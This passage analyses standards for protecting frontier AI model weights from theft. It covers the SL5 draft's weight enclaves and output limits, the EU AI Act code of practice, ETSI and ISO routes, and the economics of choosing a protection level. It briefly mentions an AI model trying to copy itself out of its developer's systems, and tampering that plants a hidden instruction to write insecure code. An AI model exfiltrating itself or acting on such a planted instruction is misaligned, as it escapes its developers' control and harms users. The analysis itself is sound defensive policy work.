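How demanding an overlay is depends on the threat its drafters have in mind. NIST is developing its own overlays for AI systems, which use the same format as the SL5 draft but are not designed for the same attacker. NIST describes them as an optional starting point, and its outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026), assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls.

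### Limiting what can leave

The catalogue's version of SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration but doesn't specify how. The fictional company Alder, whose alert went off only above 5 gigabytes a day, could claim to meet this requirement.

Under the SL5 draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", separate parts of a network that has no connection to the outside. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which should make theft take unacceptably long even if nobody notices the attempt.

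The draft gives no figure, but a simple calculation illustrates a possible limit. Suppose a thief could compress a one-terabyte model to 100 gigabytes, and the developer wants the theft to take at least ten years. The total data leaving the enclave would have to stay below 10 gigabytes a year, or about 27 megabytes a day, which is roughly seven million tokens at four bytes per token.

That is tight for a company with thousands of AI agents doing research. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan for less capable models to carry out. The method also works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs. Otherwise, the developer has to find another control.

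The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly to each other, so large transfers have to be made on encrypted physical media. The Task Force concedes that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule, and it has asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough.

### Why the first version starts with buildings and chips

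Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Adding shielding to a finished data centre takes longer than changing a password policy, which a company can do in a week.

The draft calls for AI chips that can block the host computer's access to their memory, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a design. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the host's processor for protection, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 may find no suitable chip.

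The shielded racks are another example. They must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, which cuts the signals' power by a factor of ten billion. This should stop an attacker outside from reading the chips' emissions, the same kind of signal that EUCLEAK exploited. The appendix includes the question of whether a weaker specification would be enough.

The Task Force leaves much of the standard to later versions. It plans a detailed comparison with Impact Level 6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that work with secret information. The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a type of insider threat, but does not yet include specific defences against it. MATS's description of a research placement, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists planned work that includes the next version, implementation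 guidance and cooperation with NIST on voluntary industry standards.

### The price of SL5 and the missing inspector

Under SL5, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because all code there needs testing and a digital signature first. They also could not bring phones or other wireless devices into the protected areas. Less restricted experiments could continue elsewhere on the closed network, but without direct access to the weights.

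Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about protecting research know-how. They expect that reaching the top two levels would change how organisations operate and perhaps require government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for hardware, software, staff and buildings. Both suggest that even a very rich company might struggle to reach SL5 alone.

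Staff vetting is one reason. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. But a private company can't use everything a government can in a security clearance, and the Task Force doubts that private vetting is enough against a state. The draft also has the most trusted staff rescreened only every 13 months, while RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes extensive screening every six months for people with access. Continuous monitoring may make up for the longer gap, but the difference shows that even basic figures are unsettled.

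Verification is the weakest part of the draft. The draft says developers should test a sample of chips before accepting them, which checks whether the hardware works as promised. But the developer's own security chief or site security manager accredits the buildings. The Task Force lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A developer under pressure to start a training run would have a reason to approve its own site.

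No laboratory yet tests SL5 protections by attacking them, as laboratories do with smartcard chips. The Task Force is working towards such tests. MATS reports that the Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, and its placement page lists methods for simulated attacks at this level as planned work. Until such tests exist, the draft's claim to match a state's best operation rests on its writers' judgement.

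## Whether the AI baselines could be extended to graded weight protection

There are four plausible ways to give the general AI documents attacker grades like those in IEC 62443, the Common Criteria and the draft SL5 Standard. These ways differ in who has to agree and in whether a developer could ignore the result.

### Four routes to a scale

| Route | Who would have to agree | How long comparable work took | Related projects known by October 2026 |
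|---|---|---|---|
| An ETSI companion document that defines "proportionate" | ETSI's AI security committee | About 19 months from the UK consultation to EN 304 223 | TS 104 216 on assessment; TR 104 159 on generative AI |
| A frontier-developer profile of the AI Controls Matrix | The Cloud Security Alliance and its contributors | Under 18 months between versions 1 and 1.1 | None known |
| A new part or technical specification beside ISO/IEC 27090 | National standards bodies | Four years for ISO/IEC 27090 | None known |
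| A law or official code that cites a level | A legislature or regulator | Nine months to draft the EU's code on the most capable models | That code mentions RAND's study as guidance |

Standards bodies don't announce all their early work, so the last column may miss something.

ETSI could define "proportionate" without amending EN 304 223. It might only need to say that if a model could substantially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, protections for its weights are proportionate only when no employee can read the weights directly. This is close to RAND's SL3. The definition would naturally go in TS 104 216, because assessors will use that document. But conformity with EN 304 223 doesn't depend on TS 104 216, so a developer could reject the definition. To make it binding, ETSI would have to amend EN 304 223, and national standards organisations would have to vote again.

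The other planned ETSI document, TR 104 159, looks less suitable. ETSI promises "more prescriptive specifications" for generative AI where necessary, but the subjects it lists are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality risks and copyright. The confidentiality risks could include risks to the weights, but most of the list concerns what models produce.

A profile of the AI Controls Matrix would need the fewest people to agree. It would select existing controls and set the values that the matrix leaves to the developer, such as how much data may leave the weight servers before an alert goes off. The Alliance already writes separate guidelines for five roles, so a version for frontier developers would fit its existing practice. The Alliance couldn't make anyone adopt the profile, and a STAR certificate would have to state the profile's level separately, since the STAR levels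 measure something else.

An ISO/IEC standard would have the widest international recognition but take the longest to produce. IsecT estimates that an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare, agree and release. A project that started in January 2027 would then finish in 2030 at the earliest, after the date by which the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready for SL5. The new standard would also need a wider scope than ISO/IEC 27090, which covers only threats specific to AI. IsecT notes that ISO keeps improving its standards after publication, but a revision of ISO/IEC 27090 would still cover only those threats unless the committee changed the scope.

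Only a law could make a developer reach a level of protection it didn't want. The EU has come closest to doing this, but it has not set a level.

### The EU duty and the "Security Goal"

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, shows that this protection should take account of model theft and accidental leaks, and that securing the weights could help provide it.

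"Adequate" is as vague as "proportionate". But the duty applies only to models whose misuse could harm the public on a large scale, so a developer can hardly argue that adequacy should be judged against its own commercial loss.

A voluntary code of practice provides the details. Independent experts led the nine-month drafting of its security part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways, and that the duties start on 2 August 2025 and enforcement on 2 August 2026.

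Unlike the five general documents, the EU Code requires each signatory to state, in a "Security Goal", which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

The EU Code also includes a kind of grading. Signatories sort risks into tiers and describe which security measures they would need at each tier. Protection should therefore rise as a model becomes more capable. But each signatory draws up its own tiers and decides which attackers to expect. A company could name only criminals and insiders, arguing that it doesn't expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

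Whatever its goal, a signatory must adopt a list of measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Several of the listed measures are stricter than anything in the UK Code or EN 304 223.

| Subject | What the EU Code requires | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A register of every device and location that stores weights | How many copies there may be |
| Stored weights | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip | When encryption is "appropriate" |
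| Running models | Decryption only into memory that doesn't keep its contents; hardware isolation "as appropriate" | When hardware isolation is appropriate |
| Access | Multi-factor login; a check of all authorisations at least every six months | How many people may read the weights |
| Output | Stronger interfaces, for example with limits on output | The limit |
| Staff | Background checks and periodic integrity tests | How thorough and how frequent |
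| Testing | Frequent simulated attacks | Outside reviews, which a company needs only if its own expertise is inadequate |

If the fictional company Birch signed the EU Code, it would have to improve its security by keeping a register of its 60 full copies of the weights and checking its access list twice a year. Its Security Goal would have to cover threats from insiders, so Birch would also have to explain how letting 250 people read the weights is compatible with that goal. It might still find an explanation, since the Code calls for limiting the number of people with direct access but gives no figure.

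Birch would have to give that explanation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a report that describes its goal, its measures and how they meet the goal. The report also covers how far the measures match international standards or guidance such as RAND's study. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, so it can compare Alder with Birch, which their customers can't do. However, a company's best model may be the one most worth stealing, and if the company keeps it for internal research, there is no launch to trigger a report.

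The EU Code's drafters may have considered a fixed security level and dropped it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published sample safety frameworks to show what compliance could look like. One sample, apparently written for an earlier draft of the Code, requires security that meets "at least RAND SL3". The equivalent summary in the sample for the final text refers only to "threat actors" (METR, 2025). The samples are indirect evidence that the drafters considered a minimum level.

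A common level of protection could still emerge without a new law. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which the European Commission describes as a way to apply the EU Code coherently. Signatories may also rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions. A graded standard for weights would therefore be useful immediately, even if a private association wrote it and the AI Office accepted it only as guidance.

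### The planned European standard covers something else

Providers may rely on the EU Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published, according to the copy of the Act on the website of DATUREX, a German data protection firm. If that standard required little protection for weights, it could give providers an easier way to comply than the EU Code does.

The main European standard in preparation on AI cybersecurity doesn't serve this purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft from May 2026, supports a different article of the Act, one that concerns high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models. The project began on 2 October 2024, according to DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), and publication is planned for 12 January 2027, about 27 months later.

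The draft does define "model weights", and it defines "model theft" as copying a model or its parameters, for example "through direct access" or through repeated queries. CEN-CENELEC took the definition of model theft from the April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090, adding only the mention of parameters and a note. The ISO/IEC draft therefore included both kinds of theft, which supports the view that the published standard does too.

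But other parts of the European draft suggest a narrower definition, centred on queries to the model. The draft classes model theft as a "confidentiality attack" and describes such attacks as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces. A thief can copy a file without using any of these. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a company could apply it properly and still need those standards to protect against most of the routes in RAND's list.

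The committee seems able to describe attackers, since its clause on testing with deliberately misleading inputs has a section on what the tester should assume the attacker knows. The table of contents lists no similar section under confidentiality testing. Knowledge is also only one part of what makes an attacker dangerous, as the Common Criteria's five factors show.

### What researchers asked for in 2026

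Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the most direct request for graded standards in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed experts from industry, government and civil society, and 14 people then scored possible priorities at a workshop. Seven more experts judged how hard each priority would be to implement. AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

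The group ranked the things a standard would need higher. Hardware that protects weights while a model runs came fourth, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-resistant device for weights eighth. This order makes sense because a committee can require SL5 weights to be kept in a sealed device, but no one can conform until a manufacturer builds one.

Gekker and colleagues suggest standards for weights that specify which technical controls, access rules and monitoring SL3 to SL5 require. The standards should also explain when each level applies, which controls satisfy it and how an organisation can verify that it complies. RAND's benchmarks already do part of this, though RAND warned companies not to use them as a standard.

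They also want measurable requirements. They reject wording such as "adequately protect" in favour of specific encryption, access controls and network separation. For monitoring, a standard should specify how quickly a system must detect an attack, how much it must cover and how many false alarms it may raise. An assessor could then check whether Birch's alert at 200 gigabytes a day meets the stated limit.

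Another proposal is a grid of security objectives, such as isolation and redundancy, against components, such as hardware, networks, models and data. Drafters could spot missing combinations as empty cells, for example if a standard required isolation for networks but never considered it for models. The AI Controls Matrix already classifies its controls in a similar way, so the grid would add little unless it also gave a strength for each cell.

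Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits security for frontier developers, and the paper discloses that more standards could bring it more business. The wider group of experts produced the ranking, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. But Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop, so the ranking is not fully independent of the company's interests. Only 14 people scored, so a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little.

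Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, ask the US standards institute NIST for voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance. The paper is about tampering, such as a hidden instruction that makes a model write insecure code. They credit RAND with a threat model and a set of defences for keeping weights secret, but say nobody has defined security levels for integrity. If someone did, developers could have one scale for theft and another for tampering. IEC 62443 already handles this kind of split by setting a separate target for each group of requirements.

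### The case for extending the general documents

The argument for extending the baselines is that adding levels to them should be easier than building a new system of standards and certificates. Their wording already leaves room for a scale, auditors already check organisations against some of them, and other sectors already grade protection by the attacker it is meant to stop.

A graded scale could fill the gaps in the wording without contradicting any requirement. But because the wording is open, a developer could also decline to use the scale. An extension would bind developers only if a customer, a law or the standards body required it.

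Existing auditors could do some of the work. They know how to check an access list against a rule, so they could confirm that no employee at Alder can read the weights directly. They are less prepared to judge whether a team of 100 professionals could get around the rule. Under the Common Criteria, specialised laboratories make that kind of judgement. Accrediting similar laboratories for AI data centres would mean building much of the new system that extending the baselines was supposed to avoid.

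The precedents from other sectors support creating a graded standard more than adding grades to a general one. IEC 62443 is easier to apply because many plants use similar equipment, and the Common Criteria because laboratories can take products apart. Frontier developers, however, are few, build much of their infrastructure to their own designs and can't submit a data centre for destructive testing.

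The general documents may also not all be suitable places for a scale, though the idea of extending them implicitly assumes that they are. The SL5 draft can build on NIST's detailed catalogue, whereas EN 304 223 has no provisions on staff vetting or physical security that could be graded. A short reference to an outside scale would make more sense for EN 304 223 than a set of its own levels. The AI Controls Matrix already covers these subjects, so it is a better candidate for full extension.

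### Practical objections

A baseline has to suit everyone, and small organisations, such as the one with the pest control chatbot, would ignore a standard written for frontier developers. This is a good reason to keep high protection levels out of the main text, but they could still go in a separate profile. Banerjee and Aarne restrict their proposals to frontier systems for the same reason. The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

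Deciding who falls under the profile is harder. The AI Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of total computing. The chairs of the EU Code's drafting group assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A comparison with the best open model, as in the exemption, adjusts as the technology advances, but someone has to decide which of the two models would be more dangerous in an attacker's hands.

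Consensus takes years, and at ISO's usual speed, a standard could describe the defences of two or three generations ago. Gekker and colleagues warn that developers have less and less time to adapt after each advance in AI. However, ETSI and the EU drafters moved much faster than ISO, so long delays are not inevitable. The EU Code's chairs proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A scale could also keep its attacker classes fixed and update only the measures, because descriptions of attackers' budgets and team sizes go out of date more slowly than lists of software flaws.

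**Few companies need the top levels.** A standard for those levels could still be valuable with only 5 to 15 companies in scope, if one theft could affect millions of people. A full international process may seem excessive for so few companies, and their security chiefs could meet in one room. But they might agree on whatever they already do, so other experts need a real say, including people who have carried out or investigated state operations.

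**Much of the knowledge about state attackers is secret.** Gekker and colleagues say public reports cover only a fraction of attacks, especially against valuable targets. A public committee could therefore write an SL4 that an intelligence service already knows how to defeat. RAND's classes reduce the problem because they describe an attacker's people, time and money without revealing techniques. Officials with security clearances could also review a draft and report only which requirements are too weak. Outsiders would have to trust that judgement without seeing the evidence, which is uncomfortable but common in defence work.

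Whether publishing a defence helps attackers depends on the defence. If Alder published its alert threshold of 5 gigabytes a day, a thief would know to take slightly less. But if a cable physically can't carry more than a small share of the weights in a year, knowing that limit gives the thief almost no advantage. High-level requirements should therefore rely mainly on limits that hold even when the attacker knows them. Developers can keep layouts, suppliers and alarm settings confidential from everyone except an assessor or regulator.

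**High levels are hard to verify.** Simulated attacks are the obvious test, and Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked specifications for top-level attack exercises second for cost-effectiveness. But a few failed attacks prove little. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

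(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If ten attempted attacks all fail, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 26 percent. To show at the same confidence that fewer than 5 percent of attacks would succeed, they would need 59 failures in a row. No developer can host 59 attack operations that each take a team of 100 people a year.

Assessors can test security better by using the head starts in RAND's benchmarks, which give testers employee credentials and let them attack each layer separately. They can also measure some things directly, such as how much data a cable carries. These methods could support a claim to SL3 fairly well. A certificate for SL4 or SL5 would have to rest partly on engineering arguments, and assessors should state this in the certificate.

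### When others bear the loss

None of these objections rules out a scale. A more basic problem is that a scale might change very little if each developer could choose its own level, as plant operators choose their own targets under IEC 62443. A frontier developer may know a good deal about what its model could do in the wrong hands, but other people would suffer most of the damage.

Suppose a company compares three levels of protection. Theft would cost the company itself $400 million, and the total damage, including harm to outsiders, would be $10 billion. The sensible choice is the level with the lowest value of

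*c* + *p* × *L*

where *c* is the yearly cost of protection, *p* the yearly chance of theft and *L* the loss. All the figures are invented.

| Level | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft | Cost plus the company's expected loss | Cost plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | $10 million | 10% | $50 million | $1,010 million |
| SL3 | $40 million | 4% | $56 million | $440 million |
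| SL4 | $150 million | 1% | $154 million | $250 million |

A company that counts only its own loss chooses SL2, while one that counts everyone's chooses SL4. Even a careful, honest company can choose SL2. Moving from SL3 to SL4 costs the company $110 million a year and reduces its own expected loss by only $12 million, while outsiders gain $288 million.

In this example, a regulator would need a more precise estimate of how well SL4 works than of the total damage. With these costs and chances, SL4 is best whenever the damage exceeds about $3.7 billion, so the choice is the same whether the true figure is $5 billion or $50 billion. But if SL4 reduced the chance of theft only to 3 percent, its total would rise to $450 million and SL3 would be slightly better. RAND's experts disagreed about how effective these higher levels are, so a legislature that demanded the highest one could waste a lot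 of money.

Developers have reasons to consider more than their direct losses. After a publicised theft, they could lose government contracts and staff, and face investigations. In the example, SL3 becomes the company's best choice once its own loss exceeds $500 million. But developers face these penalties only if someone discovers the theft. Banerjee and Aarne point out that companies already have strong commercial reasons to prevent outages, which reduce revenue immediately. Customers may never notice that a model has been copied, because it keeps working as before.

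Making the company legally liable for everyone's losses might encourage somewhat better security, but it can't replace a minimum level of security. Victims would have to show that an attacker used the company's model, obtained it by theft and couldn't have done the same harm with another one. The losses from a large enough disaster would also exceed what the company could pay.

The safety frameworks that developers publish do little to define how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. The frameworks often used terms such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions. A company that never states its tolerance still sets one through the measures it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it loosens. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which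 could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

A common minimum would help with that last problem among the companies it covers, because none of them would be at a disadvantage for spending more on security than the others. A developer in a country without the rule could still spend less, and a theft of its weights could harm people everywhere.

Strict access limits slow down researchers, including those who look for dangerous behaviour in the model, so outsiders could lose some protection as well as gain it. The harm from a theft also shrinks as similar models become freely available. A sensible minimum level of protection would therefore depend on how far a closed model is ahead of the best open one, and would fall as that lead shrank.

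If most of the benefit goes to the public, the public could pay part of the cost. Gekker and colleagues propose partnerships in which governments help to fund measures that companies can't justify commercially. They also prioritize government vetting of key staff, which money alone doesn't buy. Without such help, only the richest companies might be able to meet a high minimum.

The developer should not choose the level alone, and neither should a committee made up mainly of companies that would pay for the result. Engineers are well placed to judge what it takes to stop an OC4 operation, but how much risk of such a theft the public should accept is a political question for a legislature or regulator. The EU comes closest to this arrangement, since the AI Office already receives each signatory's Security Goal. But with no agreed scale or minimum, the AI Office would have to argue case by case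 that a goal was too low.
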